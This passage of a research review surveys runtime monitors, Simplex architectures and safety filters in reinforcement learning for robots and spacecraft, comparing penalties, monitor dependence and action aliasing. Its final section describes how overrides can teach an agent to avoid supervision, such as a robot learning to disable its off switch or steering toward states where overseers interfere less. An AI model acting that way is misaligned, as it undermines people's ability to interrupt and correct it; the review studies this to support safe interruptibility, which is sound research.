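Two later papers co-authored by Sha are harder to reconcile with the pendulum result. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the network's action with the backup's in the training record, much as the failed pendulum set-up did. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) stores the backup's actions in a separate record and trains on more of them when the machine is close to its safety limits. Neither method adds a penalised row for a rejected proposal.

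In both systems, however, the monitor responds to the machine's state, not to the proposed action. It takes over when the machine reaches a boundary set inside its safety limits. By then the network has already made its mistake, so the record contains both the mistake and its real consequences. Cao and colleagues also use a reward that reflects whether the machine is moving towards or away from its safety limits at every step. Their networks therefore get information about bad actions that the pendulum networks lacked.

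Mao and colleagues tested whether the network depended on the backup by switching the backup off on a real four-legged robot in the 1st and 20th training episodes. They report that the network had learned to stay safe by the 20th, after 300 seconds of running. They also compared their system with Neural Simplex on a simulated course with rough ground and ice. Their robot reached four waypoints, while the Neural Simplex robot collided after two. But their backup also completed the course by itself, in 55.5 seconds compared with 45.3 for the full system. The backup updates its physical model during operation, so the better result may be due more to the backup than to how the network learned.

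### Simplex on physical machines

Engineers can also use Simplex with neural networks without feeding anything back into training. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Each uses a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to keep the network apart from the monitor and backup, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side should leave the safety functions intact.

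Their first machine is a Furuta pendulum, which balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds, where 0 means perfect balance and 1 marks the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when it falls below 0.1, another strict reverse condition. The backup also takes over if the network's output arrives late. In one demonstration, a push sent the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control, and the backup steadied it before handing control back.

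This monitor checks the current state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee needs the prediction, because a single bad command could put the pendulum in a state from which it can't recover. They left the prediction out to save computing time and because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. No such failure occurred in their experiments.

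Their second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor using a laser scanner and a camera. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, and then stops it. A person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again, as in the early Simplex systems. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

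Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still finished the course, with the monitor slowing it near the walls, but it weaved, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. They mention fine-tuning a network on the physical machine as a possible use of their architecture. In these experiments, though, both networks kept the weights learned in simulation, and the monitor's interventions changed only the commands sent to the motors.

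## 880 agents trained with and without runtime assurance

In their pendulum comparison, Phan and colleagues did one training run for each combination of algorithm and record. Reinforcement learning starts from random network weights and explores at random, so two runs of the same program can produce very different controllers. Hamilton and colleagues therefore trained ten controllers for each of 88 set-ups, 880 in all, using a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) for each of the ten. They then ran every controller 100 times with a monitor on and 100 times with it off.

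They had also rerun published studies with the original code and found that some had given easier starting positions only to the safe method, or had tuned only its settings. Once they removed such differences, almost all of the improvement credited to the safe methods disappeared.

### Three tasks and five training records

In the simplest task, the controller must keep a pendulum within one radian (about 57°) of upright for 200 steps. The other two are docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three. A 12 kg spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving any faster counts as a crash. In both docking tasks, the monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

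The five set-ups differ in what they write into the training record:

| Set-up | Monitor in training | Action recorded | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Off | Proposed | None |
| Violation penalty | Off | Proposed | Deduction when the controller breaks a safety limit |
| Monitor only | On | Proposed | None |
| Intervention penalty | On | Proposed | Deduction when the monitor intervenes |
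| Corrected action | On | Executed | None |

A sixth set-up, based on Neural Simplex, remained untested.

Hamilton and colleagues used two learning algorithms, the on-policy PPO and the off-policy SAC. Each row of PPO's training data also contains the probability that the controller would choose the recorded action. In the corrected-action set-up, the recorded action is the monitor's, which the controller might hardly ever choose. PPO controllers trained on such rows docked in at most 3% of runs, and never with the monitor off. SAC learned the pendulum from the same kind of data without difficulty, as Krasowski and colleagues' reasoning about off-policy learning would suggest.

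The experiments used four kinds of monitor. An explicit monitor checks the spacecraft against a safe region that engineers defined in advance. An implicit monitor simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the spacecraft safe. Either can work as a simplex monitor or a safety filter. The pendulum had only an implicit simplex monitor.

### Switching the monitor off

The table gives success rates for PPO controllers trained with the implicit simplex monitor.

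| Task | Intervention penalty | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The 2D docking controllers trained without a penalty depended on the monitor, which intervened 137 times in an average run of 483 steps. With the monitor off, the spacecraft exceeded the speed limit for 148 of the 176 steps in an average run and usually failed to dock.

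The pendulum results in the table show no dependence on the monitor, but the controllers had little need to rely on it in this task. Even the PPO controllers trained without a monitor triggered no interventions when tested with one. The exception was the corrected-action PPO controllers, which kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the monitor on but for only 65 on average with it off.

Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers trained with a monitor sometimes become dependent on it. They conclude that such training always carries this risk and that a penalty reduces it, but that which controllers become dependent is a matter of chance. Even in the set-ups they marked as dependent, some of the ten controllers did not depend on the monitor, and they expect that other seeds would have given different results. The published averages pool all the runs of a set-up, so they don't show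 how many controllers were affected. A success rate of 0.34 could mean that three or four controllers nearly always dock, or that all ten dock about a third of the time.

### Penalties with and without a monitor

The next table compares the two penalised set-ups for PPO, again with the monitor off during testing. The number in brackets is the average number of steps per run spent over the speed limit.

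| Monitor type | 2D, violation penalty | 2D, intervention penalty | 3D, violation penalty | 3D, intervention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 0.68 (1) | 0.89 (1) | 0.89 (1) | 0.93 (1) |
| Implicit simplex | 0.93 (1) | 0.46 (148) | 0.79 (1) | 0.92 (1) |
| Explicit filter | 0.69 (1) | 0.80 (153) | 0.89 (1) | 0.89 (6) |
| Implicit filter | 0.76 (1) | 0.77 (156) | 0.80 (1) | 0.00 (78) |

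The violation-penalty controllers had no monitor in training, so the four rows in their columns are repeats of the same set-up, as far as the paper describes them. Their success in 2D still ranges from 0.68 to 0.93, so even with ten seeds, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 may be due to chance.

The speeding figures are much steadier, and they show a dependence on the monitor that success rates hide. With the explicit filter in 2D, switching off the monitor lowered success only from 0.93 to 0.80, but the controllers then spent 153 of 391 steps over the speed limit.

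Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the violation penalty with no monitor was the most effective set-up overall. If training itself must be safe, they recommend the intervention penalty with an explicit simplex monitor. They think simplex monitors work better than filters because they intervene only at the last moment, which leaves the controller free to explore, whereas filters start correcting it earlier.

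The implicit filter's 3D result is probably due to a badly set monitor. The monitor intervened at essentially every step, so the networks had no influence on the flight, and three differently trained sets of PPO controllers got exactly the same average return. The violation-penalty controllers docked in 80% of runs by themselves but in only 3% with this monitor on.

The comparison between penalties is also flawed because their sizes were very different. The penalty was at least 0.1 points per step for speeding and 0.001 points for an intervention. The spacecraft earned 0.0125 points for each metre of approach, so moving 8 cm closer offset the penalty for one intervention. The penalised 2D controllers with the implicit simplex monitor triggered 108 interventions per run, for a total penalty of about 0.11 points, while docking earned 1 point.

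This may also help explain why the same small intervention penalty seemed to work in 3D. Without it, the 3D controllers averaged a return of −33 with the implicit simplex monitor on. Under the reward formula, only speeding can bring a run much below −3, so the monitor can't have been keeping the spacecraft under the speed limit. It apparently did in 2D, where the average was +2. The paper's list of rewards suggests that the intervention-penalty set-up also penalised speeding. If so, the 3D controllers would have learned from that larger penalty, because the monitor let some violations through. This explanation is incomplete, since the filters also let 2D controllers trained without the intervention penalty speed, yet those trained with it still became dependent.

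The SAC results provide little evidence about dependence in docking because the agents hardly ever docked, with or without a monitor. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to reward values that had been chosen for PPO. With a violation penalty, SAC agents mostly learned to obey the speed limit while drifting until time ran out.

The experiments all ran in simulation with exact knowledge of the state, and the networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The experiments did not include sensor noise or real machines, so they can't show what a controller learns from a monitor that misjudges its surroundings. It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the much larger networks that drive cars from camera images.

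### How large the penalty should be

Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty for future work. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) had already worked out part of the theory in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Their monitor estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the machine takes the proposed action and the backup controls it from then on. It compares this with the risk if the backup takes over immediately, and intervenes only if the proposed action adds more risk than a threshold allows.

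With a threshold of 5 percentage points, for example, the monitor would block a proposal with a 10% risk if the backup's risk were 2%. It would allow a proposal with a 96% risk if the backup's were 95%, because switching to the backup would barely reduce the risk. A monitor that used only the absolute risk would keep intervening in the second case.

An intervention ends the learner's record with a penalty, as in Phan and colleagues' penalised pendulum training, so the controller also loses any later reward. In the docking experiments, the run continued after an intervention, so a controller could keep losing 0.001 points and still dock.

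Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the trained controller when it runs without its monitor. Let p be the size of the penalty and γ the discount factor, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

```
risk without monitor ≤ risk with monitor + ε/p
loss of return ≤ (p + 1/(1 − γ)) · P + ε
```

Here ε is how far the controller falls short of the best possible score in the penalised task, and P is the discounted probability that the ideal controller used for comparison would trigger the monitor.

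A larger penalty tightens the safety bound but loosens the bound on return. With γ = 0.99, the total return can be as high as 100. If training ends 1 point short of the best score and the penalty is also 1, the safety bound adds 100 percentage points of risk, so it guarantees nothing. A penalty of 20 reduces the added risk to 5 percentage points. The factor multiplying P in the return bound rises only from 101 to 120, so the larger penalty does little harm in theory. In practice, very large penalties make the learning signal noisier, which can leave training further from the best score.

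The proof also requires that in every state the controller has at least one action that won't trigger the monitor. Any penalty above zero then makes the best controller avoid interventions. If some states have no such action, a fixed penalty can fail. Suppose an action earns 1 point now but leads, T steps later, to a state where every action triggers the monitor. With penalty p and discount factor γ, the path's discounted return is 1 − γᵀp, so the controller should still take it if the penalty is small or far enough away. With γ = 0.99 and T = 500, the penalty would have to exceed about 150 to deter it.

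Wagener and colleagues saw this problem in a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a height range. One monitor checked only the predicted height at the next step, when it might already be too late for any action to help. With this monitor, the robot committed no violations in training, but it was consistently unsafe once the monitor was removed. Another monitor planned 16 steps ahead, and controllers trained with it stayed safe on their own.

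For both monitors, larger penalties made the controller safer when run without the monitor but lowered its return. With the 16-step monitor, any penalty above zero was enough for the robot to learn to be safe, while the one-step monitor needed a relatively large one. The right penalty size therefore depends on how early the monitor acts. In *FAITH* (2026), which trains a safety filter along with the controller, cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter also made the system less safe.

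An explicit penalty for corrections may not always be necessary. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot's controller learned to need less correction when it was trained further with its filter on, even though the reward did not explicitly penalize corrections. The controller had to follow set movements, and a correction can pull the robot away from them, so the ordinary reward probably acted as a penalty.

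### Removing the monitor from training again

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers that choose both an action and how long to hold it. Longer waits reduce communication and computing but leave less chance to correct a mistake. The monitor predicts the machine's tilt at the end of the wait. If the tilt would be too large, a backup takes over with the shortest wait allowed. Each intervention subtracts 100 points from the score, while an ordinary step in these tests could add at most 10 to 18.

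The researchers trained controllers with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and compared three arrangements. In the penalty-only arrangement, the training program adjusted the penalty automatically. The table shows average waits in seconds for the best controller saved during training, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Monitor and penalty | Neither | Penalty only | Steps past the tilt threshold, penalty only |
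|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 8.0% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor in 2D | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.188 | 35.4% |

Training with the monitor gave the longest waits in every task. This seems to contradict Hamilton and colleagues' preference for a penalty alone, but the tests differ. Haroon and colleagues left the monitor on when they tested the controllers trained with it, so they measured how well the whole system performed. The monitor intervened in at most 2% of steps for the best saved versions of these controllers, but by the end of training it was intervening in about 12% of steps for the cart and quadrotor, with large differences between seeds.

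The monitor's advantage also shrank with a different algorithm. On a 3D quadrotor trained with SAC, the average wait was 0.302 seconds with the monitor and 0.310 without it, although the controller trained without it tilted about twice as much. A controller trained with only a penalty matched the monitored controller's wait and had no violations. The monitor never intervened in the monitored controller's tests, so switching it off would not have changed those runs.

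PPO benefited most from a monitor in Hamilton and colleagues' study but failed on Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, where its best average wait was about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 for DQN. Haroon and colleagues suggest that off-policy algorithms learn more easily from rare, large penalties because they can reuse the samples that contain them. A penalty that suits one algorithm may therefore suit another poorly.

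Off-policy learning does not prevent dependence on a safety filter, though. Gadipudi and colleagues trained teams of three robots to move among four obstacles with a filter on, then removed it. Without a step that distils the filter into the controller, teams trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of runs. Teams trained with IQL, an algorithm that avoids relying on value estimates for actions missing from its training records, collided in 8.0%. With 16 robots, teams trained with either algorithm collided in every run, because the training records contained no crowded near-collisions. With the distillation step, none of the three-robot teams collided, and the 16-robot teams collided in 2% to 13% of runs.

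## Filters that replace an action with the nearest safe one

Engineers call a safety filter a projection filter if it picks the safe action closest to the proposal. If the controller proposes action u in state x, the filter solves this problem:

```
choose a to minimise   ½‖a − u‖²
subject to             s(x, a) ≤ 0
```

Here ‖a − u‖ is the distance between the two actions, and s(x, a) ≤ 0 is the safety condition. The filter leaves a proposed action unchanged if it already meets the condition.

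### A barrier function in one dimension

Many projection filters get their safety condition from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive whenever the state is safe, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter accepts an action only if

```
dh/dt ≥ −α·h
```

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. While the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so the system never crosses into the unsafe region.

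Suppose a rover that can change speed instantly is driving towards a wall 4 m away. The distance h shrinks at the rover's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the limit is 2 m/s. The filter leaves a proposal of 1.5 m/s unchanged and reduces a proposal of 3 m/s to 2 m/s. If the controller keeps proposing 3 m/s and the filter runs every 0.1 seconds, the rover covers 20 cm in the first step and the limit drops to 1.9 m/s. The remaining distance shrinks by 5% per step, so the rover never reaches the wall.

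Real rovers can't change speed instantly. Suppose this one brakes at no more than 2 m/s² and is 20 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s. It just meets the condition v ≤ 0.5h, but the limit is now falling by 5 m/s every second, faster than the rover can brake. The filter has no acceptable action left, and the rover will hit the wall because it needs 25 m to stop.

According to *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026), the most serious weakness of existing barrier filters for learned driving controllers is that the usual condition constrains only the next step, and no general method produces a valid barrier function when the controls have limits. The paper's filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill, and uses the smallest margin along the way as the barrier function h. In simulations of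 a roundabout and an intersection, it prevented every collision that the learned controllers would have caused. Existing filters allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. The new filter's guarantee assumes that the vehicles share their positions and routes by radio without delays or lost messages.

Making the smallest change at each step can also leave a machine stuck. If a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round obstacle, the filter cuts its forward speed to zero at the obstacle's edge, and nothing moves it sideways. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list endless loops and unwanted resting points like this one among the side effects of barrier filters. They could remove some resting points by tuning the controller and filter together, but only for linear systems.

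### Why the learner cannot tell unsafe proposals apart

When the rover that can change speed instantly is four metres from the wall, the filter sets its speed to 2 m/s whether the controller proposes 3, 5 or 8 m/s. All three proposals earn the same reward and lead to the same next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and compare how it affects two ways of building the filter into training.

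Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment. The controller then learns from the actions it proposes, and the critic must learn the filter's effect from the data. Engineers can instead make the filter the last layer of the controller's network. The critic then receives only safe actions, and training computes how the filter's output changes with its input.

The difference shows up in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. Take a deterministic controller, which always proposes the same action u = π(x) in a given state. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, J for its expected total reward, Q for the critic's estimate and Φ for the filter, so that the executed action is a = Φ(u). For a single state, the chain rule gives:

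```
filter in the environment:   dJ/dθ = dπ/dθ · dQ/du
filter in the controller:    dJ/dθ = dπ/dθ · dΦ/du · dQ/da
```

Suppose the best speed is 1 m/s because of a tight turn ahead, and the controller proposes 5 m/s. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives every proposal above 2 m/s the same value, so its slope dQ/du is zero and the controller keeps proposing 5 m/s. With the filter in the controller, the critic's slope at 2 m/s can correctly favor slowing down. But Φ(u) stays at 2 for every u above 2, so dΦ/du is zero. Multiplying the critic's slope by dΦ/du then gives the controller a gradient of zero.

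When the action has more than one dimension, only part of the gradient disappears. If the rover can also move sideways, the filter changes a proposal of 5 m/s forward and 1 m/s sideways to 2 m/s forward and 1 m/s sideways. The controller can still learn a better sideways speed, but it can't learn to slow down. In a corner where two constraints apply at once, it may not be able to learn either.

Markgraf and colleagues conclude that aliasing does more harm when the filter is in the controller, because the gradient there is exactly zero. A critic only approximates the true values, and its estimates usually slope a little where those values are flat. These errors can help the controller escape the flat region, but the slope may point the wrong way.

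Both arrangements provably have the same best achievable return. For some algorithms that choose actions at random, such as A2C, they also produce identical updates. A2C makes a sampled action more or less likely depending on the rewards that followed, which are the same in both arrangements, and it doesn't use the critic's slope. Aliasing still affects A2C, because proposals of 3 and 8 m/s get equal credit.

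### Restoring the missing gradient

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is an intervention penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 0.5, the rover loses 0.5 points for proposing 3 m/s, 4.5 for 5 m/s and 18 for 8 m/s. The critic's estimates then increase as the proposed speed gets closer to the safe range. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the estimates also account for interventions later in the run.

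The same change to the reward does not help when the filter is in the controller, because the filter's derivative, dΦ/du, is still zero. Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance directly to the training objective, which avoids that derivative. This moves the proposal only to the edge of the safe range and ignores future interventions. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties from the original proposal. This critic can move proposals well inside the safe range if that avoids later interventions.

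They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm that trains deterministic controllers. Higher (less negative) returns are better. The columns with remedies show the returns for the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in controller | With distance term | With second critic |
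|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the controller was clearly worse on three tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or beat the penalised alternative on every task in the researchers' statistical tests, but took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 18 to 23 points in the navigation task. The paper lists identical distance-term results for the building under TD3 and A2C, so the −13.6 may be a copying error.

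A penalty can reduce interventions without improving performance. In the building task with the filter in the environment, TD3 controllers triggered 17 interventions a day without a penalty and none with a penalty weight of 1. However, their return was lower with the penalty, at −23.1 compared with −16.1.

The right weight is also hard to predict. A2C's return on the pendulum rose from −177 without a penalty to −25 with a weight of 0.5, then dropped to −156 with a weight of 2. In the navigation task, weights of 1 and 2 increased A2C's interventions from 57 per run to 100. The best route there runs close to the obstacles, and the researchers attribute the increase to the difficulty of balancing safety against progress. A squared penalty is also very small for a tiny correction, so a controller may learn actions that need slight correction at every step.

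### When a filter costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a filter need not lower the best return a safe controller can achieve. The theorem concerns the largest set of states from which some controller could avoid failure forever. A perfect filter always keeps the system in this set, and it changes a proposed action only if that action would take the system out of the set.

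The second requirement is hard to meet. With brakes of 2 m/s² and 20 m to the wall, the rover can stop from at most about 8.9 m/s. A barrier filter with α = 0.5 allows 10 m/s, which is unsafe. With α = 0.2, the filter is safe at that distance but allows only 4 m/s, so it rules out the safe speeds between 4 and about 8.9 m/s.

The theorem also assumes that every training run starts inside the safe set, that the environment and reward formula don't change over time, and that rewards are bounded. The proof compares two versions of the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value V of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of what follows:

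```
with the filter:      V(s) = max over all u of    [ r(s, Φ(s,u)) + γ·E V(s′) ]
safe actions only:    V(s) = max over safe a of   [ r(s, a) + γ·E V(s′) ]
```

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and E V(s′) the expected value of the next state. A perfect filter never outputs an unsafe action, and it can output every safe action because it leaves those unchanged. Both lines therefore take the maximum over the same executed actions. The equation has only one solution, so the best filtered controller has the same value as the best safe controller. The proof holds for any safe replacement, not just the nearest one.

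The theorem is consistent with the poor returns caused by aliasing, because it describes the best controller that exists, which training may not find. An algorithm that provably converges without a filter also converges with one, provided it still explores enough. But TD3-style training can stall where the gradient is zero, even though a better controller exists.

The experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside walls. The car had 40 or more sensor readings, which made it impractical to calculate the safe set exactly, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. One filter used a network to estimate whether an action was safe. Another simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could slow almost to a stop without a violation.

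The simulation-based filter prevented every violation in five training runs per task. The estimate-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. Controllers trained with filters matched or exceeded the final returns of the others, and in the circle task, those trained with the simulation-based filter did significantly better. The theorem implies equal returns, so the controllers trained without that filter had probably not reached their best.

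*FAITH* shows that an imperfect filter can lower the return or allow safety violations. In one test, an object moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within one unit of the centre, while the reward favours moving outwards. The best safe controller has a return of −219.4, and a controller trained with an exact filter matched it. With barrier filters that ignored the acceleration limit, the return fell to −241.4 at α = 0.5 and rose to −187.5 at α = 3, but every run at α = 3 broke the safety rule. A learned filter achieved a return of −220.6 with no violations, close to the optimum, but the paper states that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of a controller that uses this filter.

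A perfect filter also fails when no safe action exists, for example after someone shoves a robot hard. In that case, the filter in *FAITH* looks for the action with the least predicted harm. *FAITH* tested this in simulation by pushing a humanoid robot near an area it had to stay out of. With the filter, the robot stayed out in 85% of runs, sometimes because the filter made it fall away from the area, compared with 22% for an unfiltered controller.

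### Removing the filter after training

The theorem applies only if the filter stays on. Because of action aliasing, a controller that will run without its filter needs some other incentive to propose safe actions.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier filter in training with a two-part penalty. The first part measures how far the proposed action breaks the barrier condition. The second grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, but never exceeds 1 point. For the rover with a 2 m/s limit, a proposal of 5 m/s would lose 3 points for the violation and almost 1 for the distance. The navigation test multiplies this penalty by 100, while a step straight towards the goal earns at most 20 points and a collision loses 1. The scaled penalty is a far stronger signal than the 0.001 points per intervention in Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments.

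The test placed a simple robot among randomly positioned obstacles and counted how often it reached its goal in 1,000 environments.

| Used in training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Controllers trained with the filter but no penalty did worse once it was removed than controllers trained without one. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since adding the filter raised success by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The filter prevented violations during training and sped up learning, and it may also make the controller more robust. Under random disturbances to the robot's motion, the combined method scored 91.7% without its filter, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone.

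Even so, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues remove it because a filter is hard to run on a humanoid robot, which has limited computing power and noisy sensor estimates of its state. In demonstrations reported without failure counts, their physical robot steered around obstacles when told to walk into them, and climbed stairs 30 cm high that a controller trained without the method could not climb.

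Their training filter also handles only one barrier condition at a time, which lets it use a short formula instead of solving an optimisation program. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) offers a faster way to solve problems with several conditions, so that training can include more than one.

### Alternating between imitation and safety

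Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, train a controller to copy an expert and to run without a filter. They argue that adding a safety penalty to the imitation objective leaves a small violation. Suppose the expert drives at 5 m/s where the limit is 2 m/s, and training minimises ½(v − 5)² + ½λ(v − 2)², where λ is the penalty's weight. The minimum is at v = (5 + 2λ)/(1 + λ), which is 2.27 m/s for λ = 10 and 2.03 m/s for λ = 100. No finite λ brings v down to 2 m/s, and a larger λ requires smaller training steps, which slows training.

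Their method keeps the two goals separate by following each imitation step with several safety steps, which move the controller's actions towards the nearest safe ones. If each safety step halves the excess speed, seven steps leave less than 1% of it. In the main experiment, the number of safety steps per imitation step grows from one to eight during training, and the program recalculates the nearest safe actions before every step.

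The tests used a simulated racing car, with 120 starting positions per trained controller. Each run lasted up to 12 laps, or about a minute. The expert was fast but left the permitted area in 26% of its runs. Only the last row of the table shows results with a filter running during the test.

| Controller | Runs with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
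| Imitation plus penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Alternating steps, recalculated targets | 1.0% | 5.139 s |
| Expert with its filter on | 0% | 5.219 s |

The method still needs a suitable weight, which here sets the size of the safety steps. With weights of 1 or less, 12.7% of runs had a violation. But large weights did not slow the car down, unlike with the penalty.

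Cao and Borrelli prove that their method can bring the controller's actions on the training states into the safe set if each safety step consistently moves the actions toward it. The racing experiment did not meet this condition. Only 6% to 7.5% of states needed a correction, and about nine-tenths of the change from the safety steps affected states that did not need one.

The improvement seems to have come from the training data. The controller did an increasing share of the driving during training, and the expert supplied the right action for each state it reached. A safer controller reaches different states, so its training data differs too. New controllers trained by plain imitation on data from an alternating run had a violation in 3.6% of test runs, compared with 30.6% for those trained on data from a plain imitation run.

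A 1% violation rate still means about one violation per hundred minutes of racing. Cao and Borrelli call a runtime filter "a sensible fallback" because their guarantee covers only the training states. Filtering the expert removed all its violations and added less than 0.05 seconds per lap.

### Keeping the filter and learning to use it

Unlike CBF-RL, *Turning Safety into Competence* keeps its filter on after training and does not penalize interventions. Two simulated four-legged robots compete to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The paper extends the no-performance-loss theorem to such games. If both filters are perfect and the players reach an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy.

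Robots trained this way won 76.5% of their games in a tournament, compared with 56.0% for the best of eight alternatives. Four of those alternatives used the same filter, but only after training. Adding the filter after training improved their safety by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second game with separate attacking and defending roles, adding it after training cut the strongest alternative's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. The researchers explain that controllers trained without the filter kept proposing actions it had to change, which disrupted their play.

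*FAITH* found a similar effect with a simulated car. The controller's return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when it trained without the filter's corrections. Both results agree with Brorholt and colleagues' finding that adding a shield after training can reduce performance considerably. A controller that will have a filter in deployment should therefore train with it, even if training would be safe without it.

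But keeping a learned filter does not guarantee safety. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* still broke a safety rule in 10% of their simulated tournament games. Against a human opponent, a physical robot did so in two of ten attacking trials and one of ten defending trials. The researchers did not test their controllers with the filter off, so it is unclear how many violations it prevented.

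## Which learning algorithms react to being overridden

Filters and penalties change the training record, but what a controller learns also depends on the algorithm used to train it. Given the same overrides, one algorithm may produce a controller that avoids situations where a supervisor steps in, while another may produce one that behaves as if nobody ever stepped in.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to show how overrides can change what a robot learns. The robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outdoors and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 points on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. For the same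 reason, a robot might learn to disable its off switch.

An algorithm is safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents learning together, describes the condition as learning a policy that would earn the most reward if no interruption ever happened again. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning can meet this condition and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, meets it only after a small change.

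### The modified-action decision process

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the question to anything that changes an action between the controller's choice and its execution. Besides a supervisor's overrides, this includes damaged motors and errors from compressing a network to fit a small chip.

The standard model of reinforcement learning, with its states, actions and rewards, is called a Markov decision process. In state s, the policy π gives each action a probability, and the machine executes the action drawn. The modified-action process adds a function, P_A, that determines the executed action. With ~ marking a random draw:

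```
ordinary process:          a ~ π(a | s)
modified-action process:   a ~ P_A(a | π, s)
```

The environment responds to the executed action a as before. Without a supervisor, P_A is π. If a supervisor forbids some actions, P_A gives them zero probability. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks what the controller would do in other states, or inspects its network, before letting it act.

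Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a controller could avoid overrides. It could steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance, or it could change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene now. Whether training encourages either depends on what the algorithm optimises.

### One override, four algorithms

Suppose the warehouse robot can carry a box slowly for 1 point or fast for 1.2 points. Sorting indoors still earns 0.6. It no longer rains, but a supervisor stops the robot 90% of the time when it proposes to go fast, and a stopped robot earns nothing. Each episode ends after one box or one stop, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

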